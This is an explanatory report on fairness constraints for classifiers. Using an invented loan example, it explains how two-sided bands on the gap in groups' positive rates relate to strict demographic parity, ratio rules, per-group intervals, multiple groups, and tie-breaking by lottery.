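# Two-sided bounds on the gap in positive rates between groups: how a fairness band works and how it differs from strict parity

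## Groups, positive rates and strict parity

A fairness band limits how far apart two groups' chances of a favourable decision may be. Suppose a lender accepts 50 in every hundred applicants from one group and 38 in every hundred from another. Strict parity requires these shares to be equal, while a band allows the difference between them to take any value between a lower and an upper bound set in advance. The idea belongs to the study of discrimination in machine learning, a field in which engineers fit decision rules to records of past cases.

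The decision rule is a classifier, a function that takes some facts about a person and returns one of two answers. For a loan, the facts might be income, existing debts and credit history, and the answers are accept and refuse. The answer is called the predicted label, Ŷ, with Ŷ = 1 for accept and Ŷ = 0 for refuse. The true label, Y, is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan (is creditworthy) and 0 if not. The lender wants to know Y in advance but can't. A classifier is accurate to the extent that Ŷ and Y agree.

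Most classifiers work in two steps. The model first gives each applicant a score, which estimates the probability that the applicant's true label is positive. The lender then picks a threshold and accepts everyone who scores above it. A higher threshold rejects more people who would have defaulted, but also more people who would have repaid. The choice of threshold therefore trades one kind of mistake against the other, even before groups are considered.

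The group, A, is the attribute that raises concern about discrimination, such as sex, ethnicity or age. It need not be one of the classifier's inputs, and leaving it out does little to prevent discrimination, because the other inputs usually carry the same information. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States correlated slightly with being female. One such signal is nearly useless for predicting gender, but a browsing history with many of them can predict it quite well. Kamiran and Calders (2011) found on real data, in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, that deleting the attribute did not always remove the discrimination. Anyone who checks a classifier for discrimination therefore needs to know each applicant's group, even when the classifier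 does not use it.

### The loan table

Two hundred people apply for a loan, 100 from each group. The numbers are invented, and chosen to give round fractions.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy, accepted | 40 | 24 |
| Creditworthy, refused | 10 | 6 |
| Not creditworthy, accepted | 10 | 14 |
| Not creditworthy, refused | 40 | 56 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The table includes the true labels of the people the lender refused. No real lender has these labels, because people who were refused a loan had no chance to repay it.

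A group's positive rate is the share of its members who receive the positive label. Group 1 has r1 = (40 + 10)/100 = 0.50, and group 0 has r0 = (24 + 14)/100 = 0.38. The gap is g = r1 − r0 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. It is above zero when group 1 has the higher rate and below zero when group 0 does. Throughout, group 1 is the group with the higher rate when no constraint applies. Other papers number the groups differently. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives the number 1 to the disadvantaged group, so the same gap can have opposite signs in different papers.

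A group's positive rate is the conditional probability of being accepted, given membership of the group. It equals the number of people accepted from the group divided by the group's size, not by the total number of applicants. The 50 people accepted from group 1 make up a quarter of the 200 applicants, but that fraction is not useful for comparing groups because it also depends on the group's size. In symbols, r1 = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where the bar means "given".

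A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. Its true positive rate is the share of its creditworthy members who are accepted, and its false positive rate is the share of its other members who are accepted. The last two rates also condition on the true label, so their divisors count only part of the group.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50/100 = 0.50 | 30/100 = 0.30 | 0.20 |
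| Positive rate | 50/100 = 0.50 | 38/100 = 0.38 | 0.12 |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 0.80 | 24/30 = 0.80 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 0.20 | 14/70 = 0.20 | 0 |

The true positive rate of 0.80 means that four in five creditworthy people get a loan. It is easily confused with the share of people with a loan who are creditworthy, which also happens to be four in five in group 1 (40 of 50) but is 63 per cent in group 0 (24 of 38).

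Group 1's base rate and positive rate coincide at 0.50, which is an accident of the numbers: the lender wrongly accepts ten people and wrongly refuses ten. In group 0 it wrongly accepts 14 and wrongly refuses 6, and the positive rate ends up above the base rate. Bargh and colleagues give the formula that ties the four fractions together:

positive rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

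The positive rate is 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.50 for group 1 and 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.38 for group 0. Since the true and false positive rates are the same in both groups, the whole gap of 0.12 comes from the difference in base rates. Bargh and colleagues give a similar example in which a bank screens 8,000 mortgage applications. At one setting, its classifier has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3 for both younger and older workers, yet it passes 43 per cent of the older applicants (2,600 of 6,000) and 34 per cent of the younger ones (680 of 2,000).

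"Positive label" can mean either a label in the data or a label that the classifier outputs. Kamiran and Calders define the difference in positive rates separately for each. In their example for the data, there are ten job applicants, and four of the five men and two of the five women got the job, a difference of 0.40 that exists before any classifier is trained. For a classifier, they calculate the same difference from its outputs instead of the labels in the data. In the loan table, the difference is 0.20 in the data and 0.12 in the outputs. From here on, "positive label" means the classifier's output unless "true" comes before it.

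*Classification* warns that people who predict loan default often call default the "positive" class, which swaps false positives with false negatives. In this report, "positive" always means favourable to the applicant.

### Three conditions

Demographic parity requires equal positive rates across groups, whatever the true labels:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0), or r1 = r0

This is strict parity applied to the gap in positive rates. The loan table fails it because the two groups' positive rates are 0.50 and 0.38. The condition is also called statistical parity, group fairness or equal acceptance rate. Auditors may find an equivalent version more natural, in which each group's share of the accepted should match its share of the applicants. Group 1 makes up half the applicants but 57 per cent of those accepted (50 of 88).

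That check requires no true labels, which is a large part of its practical appeal. Bargh and colleagues report that Dutch investigators used it to study eligibility checks on students with government grants. They add that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires it when an organisation uses profiling to select people for closer investigation.

Because strict parity does not depend on true labels, a lender can meet it by accepting unqualified applicants. The lender in the example can reach parity by accepting any 12 more people from group 0. It could accept the 6 creditworthy applicants it had refused and 6 others, or it could accept 12 people who will default. Either way, r0 rises to 0.50 and the equation holds. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a malicious version, in which a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group and later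 uses their poor results to justify excluding the group.

Equal opportunity looks only at the people who deserve the favourable answer, and requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0)

The loan table satisfies it exactly. The rates 40/50 and 24/30 are both 0.80, so a creditworthy applicant has the same chance of a loan in either group.

Equalised odds keeps that equation and adds a second one for the people who are not creditworthy, so that false positive rates must be equal too:

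P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0)

Here 10/50 and 14/70 are both 0.20, and the table passes again.

So a classifier can satisfy equalised odds perfectly and still have a 12-point gap in positive rates. Neither equalised odds nor demographic parity implies the other, and when base rates differ it is hard to have both. The loan table satisfies equalised odds and fails parity. If the lender then accepts 12 more defaulters from group 0, parity holds but equalised odds fails, because the false positive rate in group 0 rises to 26/70, or 0.37. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation of a software toolkit for measuring these quantities, mistakenly describes equalised odds as stricter than demographic parity.

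Which condition is the better account of fairness depends mostly on how much one trusts the true label. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argue for the two conditions that use it. A classifier that is never wrong would accept 50 people from group 1 and 30 from group 0, a gap of 0.20 in positive rates. Demographic parity would forbid this, but equalised odds would allow it, since both groups would have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0. Hardt et al. find it hard to call a classifier discriminatory when its predictions always match the actual outcomes.

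The argument is strong if the true label is a fact about the applicant, and much weaker if the label is a product of past discrimination. Repayment is fairly close to a fact. A hiring label records a manager's decision, so a classifier that matches it perfectly will reproduce the manager's prejudices. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) make a similar distinction in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*. They recommend comparing error rates where someone can verify which past decisions were right, and positive rates where the historical decisions are unreliable.

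### Where the conditions come from

All three conditions, or close versions of them, predate fairness research in machine learning. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace them to research on school and employment tests in the United States, which grew quickly after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by race, sex and religion. In 1971 Richard Darlington listed four possible criteria for a fair test. One, which he called "starkly simple" and did not dwell on, was that test scores should have zero correlation with group membership. For a graded score, this is somewhat weaker than demographic parity, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, it is equivalent to r1 = r0.

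In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, now called equal opportunity. Three years later, Petersen and Novick considered requiring equal true negative rates as well, a pair of conditions now called equalised odds, but did not recommend it. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that part of Petersen and Novick's reasoning was wrong. They thought the pair could hold only if base rates were also equal, but it holds in the loan table, where base rates are 0.50 and 0.30. Work on such definitions largely stopped after 1976, with no agreement on which one a fair test should meet.

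Computer scientists arrived at the same equations decades later. Demographic parity has no single inventor in their literature. An early statement of the problem is *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), which sets the task of finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. In October 2016, Hardt and colleagues named two conditions on a classifier "equalised odds" and "equal opportunity". Zafar and colleagues reached an equivalent idea at the same time and called its violation "disparate mistreatment".

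Some of these papers wrote their conditions with slack from the start. Dwork and colleagues define statistical parity "up to bias ε", where ε is a small number, and for two groups and a yes-or-no decision this means that the positive rates may differ by at most ε in either direction. Zafar and colleagues put a pair of inequalities of the same form, one with ε and one with −ε, on the difference in error rates. A band is the general version, with a lower bound l and an upper bound u that need not mirror each other:

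l ≤ r1 − r0 ≤ u

Strict parity is the case l = u = 0. The loan classifier's gap of 0.12 is two percentage points too high if the bounds are −0.10 and 0.10, but falls within bounds of −0.15 and 0.15.

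## How the band is written

The band l ≤ r1 − r0 ≤ u puts two requirements on one line:

r1 − r0 ≤ u

r1 − r0 ≥ l

With u = 0.10, group 1's positive rate may be at most ten percentage points above group 0's, and with l = −0.10, it may be at most ten points below. Since l never exceeds u, a classifier can violate at most one of the bounds.

Each rate is a ratio of counts. Suppose the lender accepts a1 of the n1 applicants in group 1 and a0 of the n0 applicants in group 0. The band is then

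l ≤ a1/n1 − a0/n0 ≤ u

Both groups in the loan table have 100 members, so bounds of −0.10 and 0.10 let the numbers of acceptances differ by at most ten. They differ by 12 (50 against 38), so the lender has to change two decisions. It can accept two more people from group 0, refuse two more from group 1, or do one of each. Each decision changes the rate more in a smaller group. If group 0 had 20 members, one extra acceptance would raise r0 by 0.05.

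The lender knows the divisors n1 and n0 before it decides anything. Each acceptance from group 1 therefore raises the gap by 1/n1, and each acceptance from group 0 lowers it by 1/n0, regardless of the lender's other decisions. This means the gap is linear in the decisions, which makes the band much easier to work with than a rule whose divisors depend on the classifier.

The same two inequalities can bound gaps other than g. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) defines a general gap as the average of some quantity in one group minus its average in the other. Both averages may cover only people who meet a condition. When the quantity is the predicted label, the gap is g if the averages cover everyone, and the difference in true positive rates if they cover only creditworthy applicants.

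Strict parity needs one equation, while a band needs two inequalities. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) compares the two on COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants that researchers often use to study racial bias in predictions of reoffending. Models trained with an exact equation had the smallest differences between groups, but models trained with a tolerance of 0.0001 did about the same, so a very narrow band is hard to tell apart from strict parity in practice.

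### Symmetric, asymmetric and one-sided forms

A symmetric band has l = −δ and u = δ, which most papers shorten to |r1 − r0| ≤ δ. An asymmetric band has bounds of different sizes. With l = −0.02 and u = 0.10, group 1's positive rate may be up to ten percentage points higher than group 0's, but no more than two points lower. A one-sided cap has only an upper bound. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, give statistical tests for all three forms and for the one-sided form with only a lower bound.

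| Gap | Symmetric: −0.10 to 0.10 | Asymmetric: −0.02 to 0.10 | Cap: at most 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | fails | fails | fails |
| 0.06 | passes | passes | passes |
| −0.06 | passes | fails | passes |
| −0.20 | fails | fails | passes |

Mathematically, the band does not have to include zero. Bounds of 0.15 and 0.25 would keep the lender's gap close to the 0.20 difference in base rates and would rule out strict parity.

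A one-sided cap makes sense when someone has decided beforehand which direction is harmful. A later paper, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), fixes the adverse direction before the audit and treats any gap between zero and the tolerance as acceptable. A gap in the opposite direction needs a separate test.

The cap alone does not limit the gap in the opposite direction. A lender could accept 10 per cent of group 1 and 90 per cent of group 0, a gap of −0.80, and still satisfy g ≤ 0.10. Elzayn and colleagues work with people whose group is mostly unknown and has to be guessed from things like surname and address. Their estimate limits the size of the true gap only if the gap's sign is known, so they split the symmetric band into two one-sided problems, one with a cap at the tolerance and one with a floor at minus the tolerance, and keep the more accurate solution.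 They warn that the cap alone could admit a solution far below the floor, so they add conditions to each problem that hold the gap to one sign.

Some researchers drop the lower bound for practical reasons. *Balancing Act* (2023) covers neural networks shrunk by removing many of their connections, which can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. It caps each group's loss of accuracy at the model's overall loss plus a tolerance. Adding a lower bound would have given better control over the differences between groups, but it made the range of acceptable models small compared with the noise in the estimates, and the problem became hard to solve.

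The absolute value in |r1 − r0| ≤ δ removes the sign, which shows which group has the lower positive rate. This may suit a requirement, since it protects both groups equally, but a report of the absolute gap leaves out useful information. If a lender's gap is 0.08 one year and −0.08 the next, the two groups have changed places, but the reported gap is 0.08 in both years.

Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, compare two ways of relaxing strict parity and write that the ratio form shows which group is disadvantaged, while the difference form does not. That is true of the formulas they compare, but only because their ratio always puts the protected group's rate on top and their difference takes an absolute value. A signed difference would also show which group is disadvantaged, and a ratio that always puts the smaller rate on top would not.

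*Fairness Theatre* (2026) tests methods for correcting the predictions of early warning systems that schools buy from vendors. One method, as adapted there, treated the smaller group as disadvantaged and changed predictions in its favour without checking the sign of the gap. This could widen the gap when the smaller group already had the higher positive rate. According to the paper, a lower positive rate doesn't establish which group is disadvantaged either, because that depends on the institution.

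The meaning of the gap's sign also depends on what a positive prediction stands for. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) covers one dataset where it means passing the bar exam and two where it means defaulting on a loan. A low positive rate is therefore unfavorable to the minority group in the bar exam data but favorable in the loan data. Anyone who sets an asymmetric band has to check whether the positive prediction is the favorable one, or they may put the tighter bound on the wrong side.

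### Difference or ratio

A band limits the difference between two rates, whereas a ratio rule limits the smaller rate divided by the larger one. The best-known ratio rule is the four-fifths rule from American employment guidelines, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8. The loan classifier fails this rule because its ratio is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76.

One line of algebra connects the two. Suppose that r1 is the larger rate. Then

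1 − r0/r1 = (r1 − r0)/r1

If r0 is the larger rate, the same step works with the groups swapped. So in every case where at least one rate is above zero,

1 − (smaller rate / larger rate) = |r1 − r0| / larger rate

*Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) proves this identity and builds its study on it. The left-hand side can be called the shortfall. For the loan classifier, group 0's rate is 24 per cent lower than group 1's, so the shortfall is 0.24. The right-hand side is also 0.12/0.50 = 0.24.

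A ratio of at least 0.8 means a shortfall of at most 0.2, so by the identity |g| is at most 0.2 times the larger rate. The four-fifths rule is therefore a symmetric band whose tolerance is a fifth of the larger rate. This tolerance equals a fixed tolerance of 0.10 only when the larger rate is 0.50. The four-fifths rule is stricter than the fixed band when the larger rate is below 0.50 and looser when it is above.

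| Rates | Gap | Band of ±0.10 | Ratio | Largest gap under four-fifths | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.38 | 0.12 | fails | 0.76 | 0.10 | fails |
| 0.05 and 0.03 | 0.02 | passes | 0.60 | 0.01 | fails |
| 0.95 and 0.80 | 0.15 | fails | 0.84 | 0.19 | passes |

If the positive rate is 0.05 for group 1 and 0.03 for group 0, an applicant from group 0 has three-fifths the chance of an applicant from group 1, but the gap of 0.02 is within a band of ±0.10. When both rates are below 0.10, any classifier satisfies that band, even one that accepts 9 per cent of group 1 and nobody from group 0. A fixed band of that width is therefore close to useless for a scholarship or a senior job, where almost everyone is refused.

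A ratio rule can also allow a large disparity in refusals when acceptance rates are high. If a lender accepts 95 per cent of group 1 and 80 per cent of group 0, it satisfies the four-fifths rule, yet members of group 0 are four times as likely to be refused. Applied to refusals, the same rule fails, because the ratio is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. The difference between the groups is 0.15 whether we count acceptances or refusals, and only its sign changes. A ratio rule therefore has to specify which of the two labels it counts.

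Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. They asked five teams that had trained with one of the two measures why they chose it. All five had chosen the difference, and only because earlier papers used it.

Part of the paper's argument is theoretical. The shortfall is the gap divided by the larger rate, which is never above 1, so the shortfall is always at least as large as the gap. A classifier with a shortfall of at most 0.2 must have a gap of at most 0.2. But a small gap doesn't guarantee a small shortfall, since rates of 0.02 and 0.01 have a gap of 0.01 and a shortfall of 0.5. The paper also states that a classifier within some tolerance on the shortfall meets every smaller tolerance on the gap, which is a slip for every larger tolerance. The guarantee is consistent with the bottom row of the table, because a four-fifths rule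 guarantees a gap of at most 0.20, while the band there requires a gap of at most 0.10.

How much the choice of measure matters depends on the rates. Yeh and colleagues show that if both rates are between a and b, a gap of size d means a shortfall between d/b and d/(a + d). With a gap of 0.10 and rates between 0.40 and 0.70, the shortfall is between 0.14 and 0.20, and the two measures nearly agree. With the same gap and rates between 0.01 and 0.41, the shortfall can be anything from 0.24 to 0.91.

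Their experiments use COMPAS, where the group is race, and LIAR, a set of statements labelled true or false, where the group is the speaker's political party. They drew the parameters of 1.5 million simple models at random for each setting and calculated both measures for each model. Gap and shortfall rose and fell almost together for accuracy, which was mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, but not for false positive and false negative rates, which ranged from 0 to 1. When the models did not have the group as an input, the gaps were small without any fairness constraint, but the shortfalls still ranged from 0 to 1. Models that nobody has tried to make fair may therefore meet a limit on the gap.

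They also trained models with each measure. The choice of measure made almost no difference when the measure was a penalty in training, but it sometimes mattered with an algorithm that enforces a limit with high confidence. On COMPAS, shortfalls varied widely among models held to a small gap in false negative rates, while the two measures were linearly related among models held to a small shortfall.

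This is good evidence for ratios when rates are close to zero, but not much evidence otherwise. Most randomly drawn models are ones no one would use. The theoretical result compares the same number on two different scales, so it shows only that 0.1 is a stricter limit on the shortfall than on the gap, and a band on the gap can be made stricter by narrowing it. The experiments also concern accuracy and error rates. Error rates approach zero as a classifier improves, and ratios work best there, but the positive rate need not approach zero.

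A difference is the better measure when both rates are high, as with 0.95 and 0.80, or when the question is how many people are affected. In a group of 100, a difference of 0.12 means 12 people, but a ratio of 0.76 could mean 12 people or one, depending on the rates.

Differences are also steadier than ratios when rates are very low. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), which estimates both measures from incomplete data, notes that small shifts in the rates can change the ratio a lot. It discards every scenario with a ratio above 5 (its ratio can exceed 1 because the order of the groups is fixed). If a lender accepts two people in a hundred from one group and one in a hundred from the other, the ratio is 0.5. One more acceptance from the second group raises the ratio to 1 but changes the difference by 0.01, the same amount as it would at higher rates.

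Yeh and colleagues also accept using the difference when the law requires it or when it gives a constraint that is easier to optimise. Ease of optimisation is a weak reason for positive rates, because the four-fifths rule can be written as r0 ≥ 0.8 × r1 and r1 ≥ 0.8 × r0, and both inequalities are as linear in the lender's decisions as the band is. Their advice to report both the difference and the ratio is probably the most useful thing in the paper, and it is easy to follow because both can be calculated from the same two rates.

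### An interval for each group

A band and a ratio rule both compare the groups with each other. A third form gives each group limits of its own:

a1 ≤ r1 ≤ b1 and a0 ≤ r0 ≤ b0

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, use this as the basic problem and build the others from it. The intervals also limit the gap and the ratio. The gap is largest when r1 is at the top of its interval and r0 is at the bottom, so g lies between a1 − b0 and b1 − a0. The smaller rate divided by the larger is at least the lowest lower limit divided by the highest upper limit. If both rates must lie between 0.40 and 0.50, the gap is within ±0.10 and the ratio is at least 0.8, so one pair of limits satisfies both rules.

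The reverse is not true, because rates of 0.25 and 0.20 satisfy the band and the four-fifths rule but fall outside that interval. An interval limits the rates themselves as well as the gap between them. This is useful to a lender that has money for a certain number of loans, but it is an unnecessary restriction for one that only wants to treat the groups alike.

The intervals can also differ between groups, for instance with a minimum of 0.40 for group 0 and no limit for group 1. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* prescribes an exact rate for each group, which is an interval of zero width. This had a negligible effect on accuracy as long as the prescribed rates were close to the rate under demographic parity.

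Celis and colleagues show how to solve a ratio rule if one can solve only interval problems. Call the required ratio τ and choose a small margin of error ε. The method goes through a series of overlapping intervals, where interval number i runs from (i − 1)ε to iε/τ. For each interval it finds the most accurate classifier that has every group's rate inside, and at the end it keeps the most accurate of them all. With τ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1 there are eight intervals:

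0 to 0.125, 0.1 to 0.25, 0.2 to 0.375, 0.3 to 0.5, 0.4 to 0.625, 0.5 to 0.75, 0.6 to 0.875, 0.7 to 1

The method always covers the best classifier that satisfies the ratio rule, because that classifier's rates all fit into one of the intervals. Suppose its lower rate is 0.385. This is between 0.3 and 0.4, so the matching interval is 0.3 to 0.5. The higher rate can be at most 0.385/0.8, or about 0.48, so it falls in the same interval. The result is therefore at least as accurate as that classifier.

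It may break the rule slightly, though. For example, rates of 0.3 and 0.5 fit into the same interval but have a ratio of only 0.6. The method guarantees that the smaller rate is at least τ times the larger one, minus ε, which in this example is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.3. A smaller ε gives a tighter guarantee but requires solving more problems. With ε = 0.01 there are 80 intervals, and the one that starts at 0.38 ends at 0.4875.

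The same approach works for a tolerance δ on the difference, with intervals from (i − 1)ε to iε + δ. Each interval has width δ + ε, so the final gap exceeds δ by at most ε.

This series is unnecessary for positive rates, as Celis and colleagues say in an appendix. The ratio rule is already linear, so one can solve it directly and without the error ε. The series is for quantities such as the share of accepted applicants who are creditworthy. That share is divided by the number of people accepted, which depends on the classifier, so comparing two such shares directly can give a constraint that is not linear. If each share is compared with a fixed number instead, multiplying both sides by the divisor gives a linear constraint.

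### More than two groups

With three or more groups, each pair has its own gap. A common requirement is that no gap exceeds δ in either direction, or equivalently, that the highest rate exceeds the lowest by at most δ. For ten groups, this means 45 pairs and 90 inequalities.

A shorter way to write the band uses a common centre. All pairwise gaps are at most δ exactly when there is a single number c such that every group's rate is within δ/2 of c.

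Suppose first that such a c exists, and take any two groups i and j. Going from ri to rj by way of c covers at most δ/2 twice, so

|ri − rj| ≤ |ri − c| + |c − rj| ≤ δ/2 + δ/2 = δ

Suppose all pairwise gaps are at most δ, and let c be the midpoint between the highest and lowest rates. Those two rates are at most δ apart, and every other rate lies between them, so every rate is within δ/2 of c.

If the groups' rates are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.41 and δ = 0.10, c must be at least 0.45 because of the highest rate and at most 0.46 because of the lowest, so any c from 0.45 to 0.46 works. If the lowest rate dropped to 0.39, c would have to be at least 0.45 and at most 0.44, which is impossible.

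Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, use the centre of the band, c, to reduce the number of constraints. Ten groups then need 20 inequalities and one additional unknown. For positive rates, the optimiser can solve for c along with the other unknowns. For shares whose denominator depends on the classifier, they try values of c one at a time, much as Celis and colleagues go through their intervals.

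The centre of the band has to be free to move, because fixing it at the overall positive rate makes the rule stricter than intended. Suppose that 90 per cent of applicants are in group 1, with a positive rate of 0.50, and 10 per cent are in group 0, with a rate of 0.41. The gap of 0.09 is within a tolerance of 0.10. But the overall rate is 0.491, so group 0 is 0.081 below it, which is more than the 0.05 permitted on either side of the centre.

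The shortcut also depends on each group having a single number. In *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) study models that predict a quantity, such as income, so each group has a distribution of predictions. They limit the distance between every pair of distributions. For yes-or-no predictions, the simplest of their distances is |ri − rj|, and some centre is still within δ/2 of every group's rate. With a distance based on squared differences, three distributions can each be δ from the other two, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. The best centre is then about 0.58δ from each, so no centre is within δ/2 of all three.

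Ratio rules extend more easily to many groups. The lowest rate divided by the highest is the smallest ratio of any pair, and Yeh and colleagues' identity applies unchanged to those two groups. An asymmetric band is harder to extend because it treats a lead and a deficit differently, so someone has to choose a reference group to compare the others with.

Some auditors use the whole population as the reference. Both papers by Tang and colleagues define a group's disparity in positive rates as its own rate minus the overall rate, so the result depends on the sizes of the groups. In the loan table, the overall rate is 0.44 and each group is 0.06 away from it, so both pass a tolerance of 0.10 although the gap between them is 0.12. If the two groups' rates stayed the same but group 0 made up a tenth of the applicants, the overall rate would be 0.488. Group 0 would then be 0.108 below the overall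 rate and fail.

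## Why exact equality is seldom imposed

Makhlouf and colleagues say that exact equality between groups may be relaxed because it can be impossible to achieve or because the situation may not require it. These two reasons justify tolerances of very different sizes. Whole numbers of people, tied scores and limited data can all prevent a gap of exactly zero, but they mostly justify only a small allowance around zero. A band that lets one group keep a lead of five or ten points year after year needs the further argument that part of the lead is legitimate.

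### Whole people

Suppose a lender has 7 applicants from group 1 and 10 from group 0. The possible acceptance rates are sevenths in group 1 and tenths in group 0. Because 7 and 10 have no common factor, the only rates the groups can share are 0 and 1, so under strict parity the lender must accept nobody or everybody. If it accepts 3 of the 7 and 4 of the 10, the gap is 0.429 − 0.400 = 0.029, which is inside a band of ±0.05. The lender can stay within this band however many applicants it accepts from group 1, because the tenths are 0.10 apart and every seventh is therefore within 0.05 of one of them.

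The number of positive rates that two groups can share is one more than the greatest common divisor of their sizes. Two groups of 100, as in the loan table, can share 101 rates. If one more person from group 1 applies, the groups can share only the rates 0 and 1. It would be odd for one extra application to make a fairness rule nearly impossible to meet.

The problem is worse for error rates, which are calculated from only part of each group. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two people in one group and three in the other who have the same true label. The first group's rate can then only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second group's can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

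This reason justifies only a small tolerance, however. The lender never needs more than half a person in the larger group, which is 0.05 for a group of 10 but 0.0005 for a group of 1,000. Strict parity also equates probabilities, which don't have to be multiples of one-seventh or one-tenth. A lender that accepts 3 of the 7 could accept 4 of the 10 in group 0 and give one more of them a 2-in-7 chance. The expected number of acceptances from group 0 is then 4 2/7, which is three-sevenths of ten, although no single batch of decisions has a gap of zero.

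### Ties and lotteries

Chance is more useful when many people share a score. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (Alabdulmohsin and Lucic, 2021) gives an example that works out as follows for 120 applicants.

| Score | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0 |
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| All applicants | 70 | 50 |

The lender accepts the 20 people who are certain to repay and refuses the 60 who are certain to default, which gives r0 = 20/50 = 0.40. That leaves the 40 people in group 1 with a score of 0.5. If group 1's threshold is just below 0.5, the lender accepts all of them, so r1 = 40/70 = 0.571 and the gap is 0.171. If the threshold is just above 0.5, the lender accepts none of them and the gap is −0.40. The gap jumps between these two values as the threshold passes 0.5, without ever equalling zero.

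A lottery fills in the missing values. If each of the 40 has a chance p of being accepted, the expected gap is

g = 40p/70 − 20/50

which is zero at p = 0.7. The lender can draw 28 names out of the 40, and both rates are then exactly 0.40. If it instead makes a separate draw for each person, with a 70 per cent chance each time, the rates are equal only on average, and the number accepted will typically be off by about three.

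Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, describe the general case. For each setting of the two groups' thresholds, they calculate a smallest and a largest gap. These differ only in what happens to people exactly on a threshold, so they are equal if nobody is on one. In the example, the smallest gap is −0.40 and the largest is 0.171, and a lottery can produce any gap in between.

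The lottery doesn't reduce accuracy here, because each of the 40 is as likely to repay as to default. In other cases equal rates do reduce accuracy, but they would reduce it more without a lottery. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives an example equivalent to 40 people in group 1 who all score 0.75, and 40 in group 0, of whom 20 score 0.5 and 20 score 0. Without a lottery, the lender can equalize the rates only by accepting all 80 or refusing all 80, and it expects 40 mistakes either way. With a lottery, it can accept a random half of group 1 and the 20 people in group 0 who score 0.5, and it expects 30 mistakes. The paper also proves that the most accurate rule under strict parity needs a lottery at no more than one score in each group.

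A band is a poor substitute for the lottery. In Agarwal and Deshpande's example, no other fixed rule is allowed until the tolerance reaches 0.50. In the example with 120 applicants, Alabdulmohsin and Lucic point out that the best rule still needs a lottery at any tolerance below 12/70, or 0.171. A band of ±0.05 lets the lender accept from 25 to 31 of the 40 tied applicants, but the lender still has to choose which ones.

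Many people dislike the idea of deciding a loan by lot. Agarwal and Deshpande mention that the same person could get a different answer if the process were repeated. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019) warn in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* that randomness can make a classifier hard to use in practice. A lender can handle repeat applications by drawing once and keeping the result on file.

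*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) collects deeper objections to lotteries that equalise error rates. Random decisions discard information the lender already has, treat members of the same group differently because of luck, and can leave no group better off. These objections are strong for such lotteries, which can give applicants with credit scores of 25 and 50 the same chance of a loan, according to *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023).

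Most of this doesn't apply to a lottery among people with the same score. The lender has no information that separates them, and nobody loses out to a person with a lower score. The complaint that no group gains is harder to dismiss. The lottery gives loans to 28 of the 40 tied applicants. That is 12 fewer loans for group 1 than if the lender accepted all 40, with none added for group 0, but 28 more loans than if it refused all 40. Accepting all 40 and refusing all 40 are equally accurate, so there is no neutral way to say whether the lottery helps or harms group 1.

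The alternative is a fixed rule. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) says that some applications need one, even if it reduces accuracy somewhat or slightly violates the fairness constraint. A lender could rank tied applicants by the date they applied. But this treats people with the same score differently, and early applicants may differ from late ones in ways that matter, such as having more free time. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) proves that a finite set of fixed rules can't fully preserve a guarantee that similar people have similar chances.

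Alabdulmohsin and Lucic instead widen the lottery. Their method raises the chance of acceptance steadily from 0 to 1 over a range of scores, so a slightly higher score gives a slightly better chance. A wide range may reduce accuracy.

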